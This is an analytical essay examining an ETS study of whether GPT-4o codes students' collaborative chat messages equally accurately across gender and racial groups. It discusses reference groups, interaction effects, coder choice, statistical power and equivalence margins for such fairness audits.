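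Hao and colleagues describe the two kinds of kappa as comparable overall, with some variation between tasks. They did not test the difference in differences, which is less reassuring. The model's shortfall is 0.064 larger for Black participants than for White participants, and 0.107 larger for Asian participants than for White participants. If the groups were independent, rough 95% intervals estimated from the published ones would run from about zero to 0.13 for the Black–White difference and from about 0.02 to 0.19 for the Asian–White difference. The groups are not quite independent, since people of different races worked in the same teams, and picking out the largest of several gaps tends to overestimate it. Still, these figures are not good evidence that the model matches human coders equally well for every racial group.

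Something other than the LLM's coding seems to lower kappa for Black participants. In Model 1, agreement on their messages is less than one point below agreement on White participants' messages, yet kappa is 0.065 lower. The two human coders show a similar pattern. They agreed somewhat more often on messages by Black participants than on those by White participants, according to the same kind of regression, but their kappas are practically equal. Black participants wrote a larger share of their messages in Negotiation (38%, against 30% for White participants), and a different mix of categories could lower kappa further. The regression's team adjustments may also absorb part of a gap that shows up in kappa, if Black participants were more often in teams whose chats were hard to code.

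### Agreement with the second coder

The LLM annotator could well agree with the expert partly because it reproduces the expert's habits, since experts supplied the examples in the prompt. The third check therefore compares both with the second coder, who did not set the reference standard. Hao and colleagues fitted the same regressions to two new outcomes, whether the model's label matched the second coder's and whether the expert's label matched the second coder's, and looked for differences between groups in each.

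Neither outcome differed significantly by gender or race overall. Both gender coefficients were within 0.02 of zero. The next table converts the race coefficients from the three regressions without task effects into agreement rates for a typical person in a typical team.

| Writer's group | Model and expert | Expert and second coder | Model and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.0% | 78.2% | 73.8% |
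| Black | 77.2% | 81.4% | 73.9% |
| Hispanic | 78.4% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Asian | 78.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The model's agreement rate was about three to four percentage points lower with the second coder than with the expert, whichever group wrote the messages. Its agreement with the second coder also varied little between groups, from 73.8% to 75.6%. This small variation is by itself good evidence that the expert's habits did not produce the similar rates in the first check.

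Comparing the columns gives a less even result. With the second coder as the standard, the model's agreement was about 4 points lower than the expert's on messages by White participants and about 7 points lower on messages by Black and Asian participants. With the expert as the standard, the model did as well as the second coder on messages by White participants, but 4 points worse on those by Black participants and 3 points worse on those by Asian participants. The human coders agreed with each other more often on messages by Black and Asian participants than on those by White participants, but the model's agreement with either coder did not rise in the same way.

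This could easily be chance. Neither of the human coders' increases was statistically significant, and both comparisons rely on the same human–human figures, so they are not independent evidence. But finding no significant group difference in any single column does not show that the differences between columns are the same for every group. The researchers could test that with one regression covering both kinds of agreement, including an interaction between the writer's group and the kind of pair (human–human or human–model).

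### The conclusions and their limits

The preprint's abstract concluded that the model's coding showed no significant bias across gender and racial groups, and that this opened the way to using it in large-scale assessment. The journal version more cautiously reports that LLM-based coding is as consistent across groups as human coding, and that its use in large-scale assessment is possible. Hao and colleagues show that a model can code consistently across groups, but warn that this doesn't guarantee it will do so in other applications. For now, they recommend using such models to complement human coders rather than fully replace them.

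One reason for the caution is that the researchers tested a single version of one model, with one set of prompts. They defend the choice on the grounds that GPT-4o gives a meaningful lower bound on performance, because developers build reasoning models on top of models like it. Even if that is true of accuracy, it need not be true of group differences, since a newer model could be more accurate for everyone and still improve more on one group's messages than on another's. A testing organisation that relied on the audit would also have to repeat it with another model, because Microsoft, whose cloud service the researchers used, scheduled this version of GPT-4o for retirement on 1 October 2026 and listed GPT-5.1 as its replacement.

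Some evidence suggests that the result carries over. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2027), in *Toward Fair and Scalable Assessment of Socially Shared Regulation of Learning*, used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to code 5,830 chat messages by students working on a science task. The models' performance was stable between an underserved school context and one that was not underserved, though this is a different comparison from gender or race. Teams from the underserved context also shared more information, while the others did more planning and managing of emotions, and these differences could create or hide a gap in agreement.

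Another limit is that the codebook has five broad categories and no subcategories. More detailed categories may be harder to apply consistently. Cui, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested LLM coding using a codebook with main categories and subcategories. When the model had to choose the main category first, mistakes there carried over to the subcategory. Asking for the subcategory directly gave more stable results. If a model coding in this order chose the wrong main category more often for one group, that gap would carry over to the subcategories.

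Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that a single measure of agreement does not show which categories the model confuses. A full table of the expert's labels against the model's would show whether, for example, the model tends to mistake women's suggestions for questions and men's questions for suggestions. Both errors would lower agreement equally but give different impressions of how women and men communicate.

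Finally, the audit covers individual messages, whereas a test would report scores for people. Participants wrote about 15 messages each per task. If a person acknowledged teammates four times and the model missed one, the count would fall by a quarter. When a score adds up many messages, errors in different directions partly cancel out, but errors that consistently go in the same direction for one group do not. Hao and colleagues did not build scores from the codes, so their results do not show whether such scores would be equally accurate for men and women or across racial groups.

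## Choosing the reference group, task and coder

The ETS audit found one significant interaction, for Black participants' messages in Negotiation. This result depends on three choices the researchers made. They compared each racial group with White participants, each task with one reference task, and each of the model's labels with the expert's. Different choices would not have changed the model's labels, but could have changed which gaps appear in the results and which are statistically significant.

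### Why men and White people are the usual reference

In DIF analysis, the analyst compares each focal group with a reference group. According to Zieky's *A DIF Primer* (2003), the reference group at ETS is generally White or male test takers, and the focal groups are generally women and African American, Asian American, Hispanic American and Native American test takers. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the US testing organisation ACT, describes the same convention and extends it to language, with native English speakers as the reference group and English learners as a focal group.

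Testing organisations adopted this convention because they wanted to find questions that unfairly disadvantaged women or minority test takers, and a scale on which a negative number means "harder for the focal group" was convenient for that. Hao and colleagues chose men and White participants as the reference groups to match this practice.

Social scientists often do the same without giving a reason. *Reconsidering the Reference Category* (Johfre and Freese, 2021) examined tables from several years of two leading journals, *American Sociological Review* and *Demography*. Of 132 tables with a variable for race in the US, 92% used a reference group that included White people. Of 230 tables with a gender variable, 76% used men as the reference group. Only about half of the race tables and a fifth of the gender tables stated what the reference group was.

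Johfre and Freese have two objections to using dominant groups as the reference group by default. First, it presents those groups as normal and everyone else as a deviation. They cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased gender stereotyping, because it made boys the standard. Second, a regression table gives results for the reference group directly, but readers have to add coefficients to get results for the other groups. If race and gender interact and White men are the reference, the intercept is the expected outcome for White men, while the outcome for women of other races takes the most arithmetic. Results are therefore hardest to work out for the people whom research on disadvantage is often about.

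### What changes with the reference group

If Hao and colleagues had made Black participants the reference group in their simpler race regression, the table would have shown a coefficient of +0.045 for White participants instead of −0.045 for Black participants. The fitted agreement rates, which are the rates the regression implies for each group, would not have changed, and neither would the result of a test of whether race makes any difference.

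But the sign of a coefficient is easy to misread. The ETS paper gives the overall gender coefficient as −0.056 in the text and +0.056 in the regression output in its appendix. If men are the reference group, as the paper states, the positive value is correct and means that the model agreed with the expert slightly more often on women's messages. A reader who saw only the text would conclude that it agreed slightly more often on men's.

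Changing the reference group also changes which comparisons come with a standard error. The precision of each comparison depends on the data for both groups. White participants wrote three quarters of the messages, so each comparison with them has a standard error of about 0.12. If Black participants were the reference, the standard errors for Asian and Hispanic participants would be about 0.15, assuming that the groups are roughly independent, and the study would look less precise even though the data were the same.

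Readers can calculate the Asian–Black difference from the published coefficients (0.017 + 0.045 = 0.062), but not its exact standard error, which depends on the covariance between the two estimates. *Overcoming the Reference Category Problem in the Presentation of Statistical Models* (Firth, 2003) addresses this problem with "quasi-variances", which the analyst publishes for every group, including the reference group. Readers can then approximate the standard error of the difference between any two groups by adding their quasi-variances and taking the square root.

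### Alternatives to the default

Johfre and Freese suggest choosing a reference category for a reason, such as being the control group in an experiment. If no category has a special status, as is usually the case with race and gender, they recommend the one with the lowest predicted value, so that all the printed coefficients are positive. In the simpler ETS regressions, the reference group would still be men for gender, but would become Black participants for race.

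Other options are the largest group, the group the model serves best, the overall average, or every pair of groups. The next table applies some of them to Negotiation. The first column of results gives the rate of agreement between the model and the expert, as fitted by the regression that includes task. The other columns express the same four rates as differences in log-odds.

| Writer's group | Fitted agreement | Compared with White (largest group) | Compared with Hispanic (best-served group) | Compared with the average message |
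|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | reference | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| Black | 62% | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.33 |
| Hispanic | 72% | +0.04 | reference | +0.11 |
| Asian | 63% | −0.37 | −0.41 | −0.30 |

Using the largest group as the reference gives the most precise comparisons. In the ETS data, White participants would remain the reference for race, but women would replace men as the reference for gender because they wrote 4,537 of the 8,281 messages in that analysis. Johfre and Freese point out that this option still treats what is common as normal, and that the comparisons missing from the table, those between the smaller groups, are the least precise.

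Comparing every group with the best-served group has an official precedent. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires an annual bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Under the accompanying rules, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate, or the share of the group scoring above the median, by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The ratio measures how favourable the software's results are to each group, not whether they agree with human judgements, but an analyst could choose a reference group for agreement rates in the same way.

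Under the rule, the reference group is whichever group has the highest rate. In a worked example in the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic applicants have the highest rate (64.2%) and White applicants the lowest (37.5%), so the impact ratio for White applicants is 0.58. If an auditor had used White applicants as the reference group by default, every other group's ratio would have been above 1.

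The weakness of this approach is that the best-served group may be a small one that did well by chance. When the same example splits applicants by both sex and race, the 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men tie for the highest rate, at 75%. If the fourth man in the smaller group had also scored above the median, that group's rate would have been 100%, and White men's impact ratio would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in White men's scores. The rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the 168 applicants.

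The ETS data have a similar problem. Hispanic participants have the highest fitted agreement in Negotiation, but they wrote only 106 messages there. The gap for Black participants is slightly larger against Hispanic participants (−0.44) than against White participants (−0.40). But its standard error is roughly 0.29 instead of 0.17, so only the smaller gap is statistically significant. (The paper doesn't give these standard errors. The estimates assume that results from different tasks are independent, which is reasonable if each team did one task.)

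Ratios of agreement rates can also make a gap look small. In Negotiation, the model disagrees with the expert on about 38% of messages by Black participants and 28% of those by Hispanic participants. The disagreement rate is about a third higher for Black participants, but their agreement rate is still 87% of the rate for Hispanic participants. A difference in log-odds is the same size whether the analyst counts agreements or disagreements.

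Comparing each group with the overall average removes the need to choose a reference group. Johfre and Freese call these comparisons "mean contrasts". They show which groups are above and below average, but a large group pulls the average towards itself. White participants wrote 77% of the Negotiation messages in the race analysis, so they could hardly be far from the average. Johfre and Freese therefore also suggest comparing each group with everyone outside it. *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* (2022) recommends this approach for categories such as regions, where individual pairs may not be of much interest. It raises the figure for White participants from +0.07 to +0.30, but compares them with a mixture of three groups that differ from one another.

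Testing every pair of groups treats all groups alike, but the number of tests grows quickly. Four groups have six pairs, and seven have 21. More tests require a stricter significance threshold, which makes real differences harder to detect in small groups. With six pairs, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by six, giving a threshold of about 0.008.

For an audit, it seems best to start with each group's fitted agreement rate and confidence interval, which don't depend on the choice of reference group. The analyst can then add the comparisons that matter for the decision, chosen before seeing the results. If the concern is that the model might serve any group badly, comparing each group only with White participants is not enough.

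### The interaction for Black writers in Negotiation

An interaction compares two gaps, so it depends on a reference task as well as a reference group. In the ETS regression, the interaction between being Black and the Negotiation task is −0.748, with a standard error of 0.318 and a *p*-value of 0.019. To see what it consists of, it helps to calculate the fitted agreement in each task:

- White participants, reference task: 1.332, or 79%
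- White participants, Negotiation: 1.332 − 0.430 = 0.902, or 71%
- Black participants, reference task: 1.332 + 0.347 = 1.679, or 84%
- Black participants, Negotiation: 1.332 + 0.347 − 0.430 − 0.748 = 0.501, or 62%

In Negotiation, the log-odds of agreement are 0.401 lower for Black participants' messages than for White participants' messages, a gap of about nine percentage points. In the reference task, they are 0.347 higher, or about five points. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, −0.401 − 0.347 = −0.748. Nearly half of it therefore comes from the model's higher agreement on Black participants' messages in the reference task. That higher agreement could easily be due to chance, since the 0.347 estimate has a standard error of 0.268.

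With the third task as the reference, the interaction would be about −0.50, because Black participants' lead there is only 0.10. With Negotiation as the reference, the table would show the nine-point gap directly, as a coefficient of −0.40.

The choice can affect how serious the result seems. Randall Penfield, in a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), suggests treating DIF as small below 0.3 in log-odds, moderate from 0.3 to 0.6, and large at 0.6 or above. These bands are for test takers matched on ability, so they are only a rough guide here, but they would make −0.75 large and both −0.50 and −0.40 moderate.

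The choice of reference task can also determine which group attracts attention. Fitted agreement in Negotiation is nearly the same for Asian (63%) and Black (62%) participants. But Asian participants had almost no lead in the reference task, so their interaction is only −0.444 and not significant (*p* = 0.12). Someone looking only for significant interactions would report a problem for Black participants and overlook a gap of nearly the same size for Asian participants.

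Hao and colleagues name Letter-to-Number as the reference task, but their regression output fits Decision-Making better. The standard error in the reference task is 0.27 for Black participants and 0.17 for Hispanic participants. The two errors should be similar if the task was Letter-to-Number, where the groups wrote 283 and 277 messages. In Decision-Making they wrote 126 and 274, which would explain the difference. Swapping the two tasks also makes the fitted rates match the pattern of the kappas better in all four racial groups. The 79% and 84% therefore probably describe Decision-Making. The figures for Negotiation are not affected.

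For most purposes, the gap within Negotiation matters more than the interaction. A testing organisation that wants to use the model on negotiation chats needs to know how well it codes those chats for each group, not how well it codes letter puzzles or apartment choices. The 95% confidence interval for the Black–White gap runs from roughly 1 to 17 percentage points, so the data suggest a gap but leave its size uncertain. The analysis also included six interactions between race and task. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be about one in four.

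### Did the White group shift?

Hao and colleagues do not think the interaction shows bias against Black participants. They argue from the kappas for Negotiation that the model coded Black participants' messages about as well as a second human coder did, and that the difference arose because the model did unusually well on White participants' messages.

| Writer's group | Messages | Human–human kappa | Human–model kappa | Difference (95% interval) |
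|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,795 | 0.488 | 0.605 | 0.118 (0.027 to 0.220) |
| Black | 253 | 0.466 | 0.435 | −0.031 (−0.154 to 0.068) |
| Hispanic | 106 | 0.405 | 0.572 | 0.167 (−0.031 to 0.326) |
| Asian | 176 | 0.634 | 0.476 | −0.158 (−0.272 to −0.012) |

The kappas for White and Black participants fit this account. If the human baseline is the minimum that a model must reach, the model exceeds it by a wide margin for White participants and falls slightly short of it for Black participants.

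But this doesn't make the coding equal. The human coders' kappas for White and Black participants differ by only 0.02, while the model's differ by 0.17, so replacing the second coder with the model would create a gap that was hardly there before. The difference in differences, which is the amount the model adds to the gap, is 0.149, with a rough 95% interval from about zero to 0.30. It would be the same if the model had matched the baseline for White participants and fallen 0.149 below it for Black participants, although that would be worse for Black participants in absolute terms.

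The researchers suggest that White participants' writing may resemble the model's training data more closely. If so, the model codes these participants' messages better because of how they write. An audit should detect that kind of group difference, so this explanation also counts against treating the result as harmless. The researchers also mention chance and the possibility that White participants' messages happened to fit the codebook more clearly.

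The results for the other two groups suggest that a shift in the White group is an incomplete explanation. The model was even further above the baseline for Hispanic participants, although that difference was not significant. For Asian participants it was significantly below the baseline. Hao and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power in a small sample. Low power makes real differences harder to detect, so it can't by itself explain a significant difference. It does make a significant difference likely to be exaggerated, and this one could also be a chance result.

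The fitted agreement rates are less favourable to the researchers' argument than the kappas. In Negotiation, the second coder's fitted agreement with the expert was 64% for White participants and 69% for Black participants. The model's was 71% and 62%, about seven points higher than the second coder's for White participants and seven points lower for Black participants.

One reason kappa and the fitted rates can disagree is that kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the fitted rates for Black participants were also the raw rates, the published kappas would imply chance agreement of about 42% between the two human coders and 33% between the expert and the model. This could happen if both human coders put a large share of the messages into the same category and the model spread its labels more widely. The human coders' higher agreement rate would then give a kappa only slightly above the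 model's.

The other reason is the regression's adjustment for teams, which would raise the fitted rates for Black participants if their teams' chats were hard to code. The adjustment could be larger for one pair of coders than for another, because agreement varied more from team to team between the two humans than between the model and the expert. The raw agreement rates and a table of each coder's labels for each group would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include them.

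Hao and colleagues also note that the interaction was no longer significant when they ran the same regression on agreement between the two human coders. That doesn't show whether the model and the humans differ. If the humans' interaction had been −0.55, with its actual standard error of 0.314, it also would not have been significant. But it would have been close to the model's −0.748, and the natural conclusion would have been that Black participants' negotiation messages are hard for everyone to code. The humans' actual interaction was +0.330, in the opposite direction from the model's.

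Finding out whether the model's pattern differs from the humans' requires testing the difference between the two estimates, which here is −0.748 − 0.330 = −1.078. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.45 and the *p*-value about 0.02. They are not independent, because both use the expert's labels for the same messages, but this probably makes the true standard error smaller. A similar calculation for the gap within Negotiation, which doesn't depend on the reference task, gives a difference of −0.64 with a standard error of about 0.25. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence, since Negotiation stood out only after the researchers had looked at all the tasks. Even so, they give more reason to suspect a real difference than the paper's discussion suggests.

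The next step would be to read the messages. Zieky explains that ETS reviews a question with a large DIF value because no statistic can prove that a question is biased. Black participants wrote 253 messages in Negotiation, few enough for a reviewer to read every one on which the model and the expert disagreed. Finding that the disagreements cluster in a few phrases or in one team would help to distinguish a problem with language from an accident of sampling.

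### Choosing the reference coder

The argument about the White group also depends on whose labels are the standard. Hao and colleagues used the expert's, which is reasonable if the expert understands the codebook better than the second coder. Overall, the model agreed with the second coder only slightly less often than with the expert, but in Negotiation the choice of coder considerably changes the comparison between groups. The next table gives the fitted agreement rates in Negotiation for each pair of coders.

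| Writer's group | Model and expert | Expert and second coder | Model and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 64% | 65% |
| Black | 62% | 69% | 59% |
| Hispanic | 72% | 58% | 67% |
| Asian | 63% | 70% | 68% |

If the second coder's labels are the standard, the human baseline is how often the expert matches them. The model's lead over the baseline for White participants then shrinks to about one point, and its shortfall for Black participants grows to almost 11 points.

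Comparing all three pairs shows why. On White participants' messages, the expert and the model agree with each other more than either agrees with the second coder, so the human baseline is low when the expert is the standard, and the model easily exceeds it. On Black participants' messages, the two human coders agree with each other more than the model agrees with either of them.

For Asian participants, the choice of coder has the opposite effect. The model is about seven points below the baseline when the expert is the standard, but only two points below it when the second coder is. The evidence of a problem in Negotiation is therefore more consistent for Black than for Asian participants, even though the model agrees with the expert at nearly the same rate for both. However, all these rates are imprecise because there are so few messages. When the second coder is the standard, the interaction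 for Black participants is −0.471 and not significant (*p* = 0.12).

A consensus label would avoid relying on one person, but it is harder to produce for categories than for scores. Penfield describes a common rule for ordered scores, in which a third person rates any response that two raters scored more than one point apart, and considers it most reliable to combine all the ratings. Unordered categories can't be combined this way, and a third coder may not settle a disagreement, because all three may choose different categories.

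A project that uses the model on all its chats needs an audit that includes the messages on which the two human coders disagree. Keeping only the messages on which they agree, whose labels seem most trustworthy, would discard about 36% of White participants' messages and 31% of Black participants' in Negotiation, judging by the fitted rates. The discarded messages would be mostly ambiguous ones, so the audit would mainly show how well the model codes each group's clear messages.

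If two or more people coded every message, the analyst can repeat the comparison using each coder in turn as the standard, with little extra work. A gap that appears with every coder is unlikely to come from one person's habits. If the gap appears with only one coder, the analyst should check that coder's labels for the affected group before attributing the gap to the model.

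## What a non-significant gender effect shows

Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's agreement with the expert between women's and men's messages. A *p*-value above 0.05 shows only that a study did not detect a difference. It does not show that the difference is small or zero. To show that the difference is small, a study needs a confidence interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. No sample can prove that the difference is exactly zero, because a confidence interval that contains zero also contains small nonzero differences.

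The ETS paper doesn't always distinguish between finding no evidence of bias and showing that there is none. It reports that its race regression gives "no evidence of overall racial/ethnic bias", which is a claim about what the test detected. From the same kind of test for gender, it suggests "no overall gender-related bias", which is a stronger claim.

The *p*-value for gender was 0.37. If the model agreed with the expert equally often on women's and men's messages, about 37% of studies like this one would produce a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed. Zero is therefore plausible, but so are other values. The estimate of 0.056 is equally far from zero and 0.112, so the data fit a true coefficient of 0.112 (a gap of about two percentage points) as well as they fit no gap.

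### From the coefficient to an interval

The estimate of 0.056, which means slightly higher agreement on women's messages, has a standard error of 0.062. The 95% confidence interval takes four steps:

1. Multiply the standard error by 1.96, which gives 0.122.
2. Subtract this from the estimate and add it to the estimate. The interval runs from −0.07 to 0.18 in log-odds.
3. Add both ends to the log-odds for men, 1.230, which gives 1.164 and 1.408.
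4. Convert the results into agreement rates. The rate for men is 77.4%, and the interval for women runs from 76.2% to 80.4%.

The model's agreement could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point lower to 3 points higher on women's messages than on men's. This range is more useful than "not significant" because readers can decide whether a three-point gap would matter for their purpose.

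The minus sign in the paper's text is a mistake. With it, the interval would run from about 3 points lower to 1 point higher for women, which would be less reassuring to someone worried that the model codes women's messages badly.

The interval may be slightly too narrow, because the regression seems to count some people who did more than one task as different people. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this, since if the true standard error were 0.075, a fifth larger, the interval would only widen to run from about 2 points lower to 3 points higher.

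### What the study could have detected

A null result is informative if the study would probably have detected a gap large enough to matter, if one existed. A study's power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when the true gap is a certain size. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

A study's standard error is enough to calculate the smallest gap the study could detect with 80% power. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true gap, so for 80% of them to pass that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest detectable gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

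For gender, this is 2.8 × 0.062 = 0.17 in log-odds, or about 3 percentage points. The study would probably have detected a gap of five or ten points between women and men, so the non-significant result is good evidence that there is no gap that large in these data.

The comparison between Black and White participants has much less statistical power. Its standard error is 0.116, so the detectable gap is 0.33 in log-odds, or about 6 points. If the model's agreement were truly 3 points lower on Black participants' messages, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with about 75% for a gap of the same size between women and men.

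The *p*-value is 0.70 for Black participants and 0.37 for gender, so someone who treated a high *p*-value as evidence of equality would find the race result more reassuring. But the *p*-value for Black participants is higher because the estimate is slightly closer to zero and much less precise.

Some researchers calculate power after a study by assuming that the true gap equals the observed one. This adds no information, because the resulting power depends only on the *p*-value. The calculation is useful only for a gap large enough to matter in practice, regardless of the gap observed.

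### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and asks whether the data contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter. The analyst first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would be negligible, and then runs two one-sided tests:

- Is the true gap above the lower limit? For a margin of 0.20, the analyst tests whether the data rule out a gap of −0.20 or anything further below zero.
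- Is the true gap below the upper limit? Here the analyst tests whether the data rule out a gap of +0.20 or more.

If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the analyst can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. Each test is significant if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit being tested. The ETS gender estimate is 4.1 standard errors above −0.20 and 2.3 standard errors below +0.20, so it passes both.

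The two tests are both significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, so checking the interval is enough. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The next table applies this check to the four overall comparisons in the ETS study. Starting from an agreement rate of 77%, a margin of 0.10 in log-odds is about 2 percentage points, 0.20 is between 3 and 4, and 0.30 is between 5 and 6.

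| Comparison | *p*-value for a difference | 90% interval (log-odds) | Within ±0.10? | Within ±0.20? | Within ±0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.37 | −0.05 to 0.16 | no | yes | yes |
| Black and White | 0.70 | −0.24 to 0.15 | no | no | yes |
| Hispanic and White | 0.81 | −0.16 to 0.22 | no | no | yes |
| Asian and White | 0.89 | −0.18 to 0.22 | no | no | yes |

None of the differences is significant, but whether they count as negligible depends on the equivalence margin. At ±0.10, every comparison is inconclusive because the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. At ±0.20, only the gender comparison establishes equivalence.

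The analyst has to fix the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because anyone who already knew the gender interval could choose a margin of 0.16 and declare the groups equivalent. Hao and colleagues did not set a margin, so the table shows only which margins their data would support.

The same method works for the difference in differences, which for gender is −0.001 in kappa. A rough 90% interval, estimated from the published intervals as if the two groups were independent, runs from −0.06 to 0.05. The gender result is therefore reasonably well supported when the LLM is compared with a second human coder, at least for anyone who would accept a difference of 0.06 in kappa.

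### Margins in use

No agreed margin exists for group differences in coding. Hao and colleagues decline to propose one, arguing that the research community needs to agree on how large a difference has to be before it matters. Testing organisations have numerical limits for related problems, and an analyst might be tempted to borrow one.

The limit of 0.10 standard deviations that Williamson and colleagues recommend for the mean difference applies to groups. Their limits for a whole sample are looser. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report, practitioners widely accept a mean difference of up to 0.15 and a drop of up to 0.10 in weighted kappa from the human–human level. (Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered scores that penalises large disagreements more than small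 ones.)

Texas applied the looser limits to groups as well. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how a scoring program and human raters scored 9.7 million answers on the state's reading and language arts tests. The program's exact agreement with the final human score could fall at most 5.25 points below human–human agreement, the same limit PARCC used. The agency also applied the limits of 0.10 for weighted kappa and 0.15 for the mean difference. It checked the program against these limits separately for girls and boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students, and students learning English.

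On the eight short-answer questions worth two points, the program met all the limits on every question for girls and on seven questions for boys. This doesn't show that it treated boys worse, since the girls' result on the question it failed for boys may have been only just inside the limit. Passing for both groups wouldn't show equal treatment either. If the program's agreement were 5 points below the human baseline for girls and 5 points above it for boys, it would pass for both groups despite a difference in differences of 10 points. On average, the program was above the baseline by 3.2 points for girls and 2.4 points for boys on these questions, a difference of less than a point.

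ETS's categories for differential item functioning (DIF) do apply to the gap between groups. They classify test questions as A (negligible DIF), B (moderate) or C (large). A question belongs in category A if its DIF is below 1 on ETS's scale, which is about 0.43 in log-odds, or if it is not significantly different from zero. Under the second condition, an undetected difference counts as negligible. With few test takers, a question with large DIF could end up in category A because the estimate was imprecise, which is one reason to require a minimum sample. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines both the strictness of these rules and the minimum sample sizes.

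| Source of the limit | What it limits | Limit | Compares groups directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson and colleagues | Machine–human difference in average score | 0.10 standard deviations | no |
| Texas Education Agency | Drop in exact agreement below the human–human level | 5.25 points | no |
| Texas Education Agency | Drop in weighted kappa below the human–human level | 0.10 | no |
| ETS, category A | Difference in log-odds of a correct answer at equal ability | about 0.43 | yes |

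None of these limits was designed for agreement between coders on unordered categories. Average scores and weighted kappa require ordered scores. The limit on exact agreement could apply to categories, but it caps how far the machine's agreement with people may fall below people's agreement with each other within one group, not how much that shortfall may vary between groups.

The DIF limit has the right form but is probably too generous. Agreement on men's messages is 77%, so a drop of 0.43 in log-odds would put agreement on women's messages at 69%, eight points lower. On an exam, a gap of that size on one question has a limited effect because there are many other questions, and the testing organisation can drop the question. But an LLM annotator codes every message, so a gap in its agreement affects the whole data set.

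There is also a more general reason not to borrow these limits. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations of LLM scoring mostly use methods developed for older systems. Developers trained those systems to predict human scores, so they could expect some agreement with people. An LLM that works only from written instructions has no such explicit link to human scores.

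A better way to choose a margin is to base it on how the labels will be used. The 2023 study by Casabianca and colleagues shows how this can work for test scores. The researchers wanted to know how inaccurate the machine could be before its errors seriously affected the results. They took the machine scores for one writing question on an English test, made them worse in controlled ways, and recalculated the test takers' total scores. They repeated this with shorter versions of the test, in which the question counted for more.

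An analyst could do the same with coded messages by adding errors to one group's labels until the study's conclusions changed. With about 15 messages per person, as in each ETS task, a three-point gap in agreement means roughly one extra disagreement between the model and the human coders for every two people in the group with lower agreement. That might not matter when comparing hundreds of participants, but it could matter for individual scores.

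The scale of the margin matters too. A margin of 0.20 in log-odds allows a drop of almost four points from 77% agreement, but only one point from 95%. If the practical concern is the number of mislabelled messages, a margin in percentage points is clearer.

### Gaps that cancel out

An overall gap of zero can be the average of large gaps in opposite directions. In this invented example, each group's messages are split evenly between the two categories.

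| Human coder's category | Agreement on women's messages | Agreement on men's messages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Acknowledging | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| Both categories together | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |

A regression with gender as its only predictor would estimate a coefficient of zero. Collecting more messages would narrow the interval around zero and let the result pass an equivalence test with a smaller margin, even though the labels for how people acknowledge their teammates would still be much less accurate for women. The analyst would find the problem only by estimating the gap in each category or by adding an interaction between gender and category.

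Gaps can cancel across tasks in the same way, and this seems to have happened in the ETS race analysis. Leads of about five and two points for Black participants in the other two tasks offset the nine-point gap in Negotiation, so their overall coefficient is close to zero. The overall comparison passes an equivalence test at ±0.30, even though the estimated gap in Negotiation is −0.40.

Hao and colleagues found no such pattern for gender. Neither gender-by-task interaction was significant (*p* = 0.61 and 0.70), and the fitted gaps were small. The model's agreement was 1.8 points higher on women's messages in Negotiation, 0.1 points higher in a second task and 0.8 points lower in the third.

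These results are less precise than the overall gender result. The interactions have standard errors of about 0.15, more than twice that of the overall coefficient, because each interaction compares two gaps, each estimated from only one task's messages. The study had 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.42, which is large. In Negotiation, a rough 95% interval for the gender gap runs from 3 points lower to 6 points higher for women. There is no sign of opposite gaps in these data, but moderate ones can't be ruled out.

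The study did not look for gaps that cancel out across categories. The small number of messages is a convincing reason not to do so for race, but a less convincing one for gender. Men wrote 3,744 messages in the gender analysis, an average of about 750 per category, which is more than the 662 messages by Black participants in the overall race comparison. Some categories are surely much rarer, but comparing genders within the common ones would have been about as informative as several of the comparisons the paper reports.

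Even equal agreement within each category would leave open whether the model makes opposite errors on women's and men's messages.

### Significant but trivial differences

Conversely, with enough data, a gap too small to matter becomes statistically significant. The Texas results probably include an example. On the eight one-point questions, the program agreed with the final human score on 95.8% of girls' answers and 95.6% of boys'. The samples contained about 154,000 answers by girls and 158,000 by boys, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.07 percentage points. If the rounded figures are accurate, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is almost three standard errors from zero (*p* < 0.01), but it amounts to one extra disagreement in every 500 answers.

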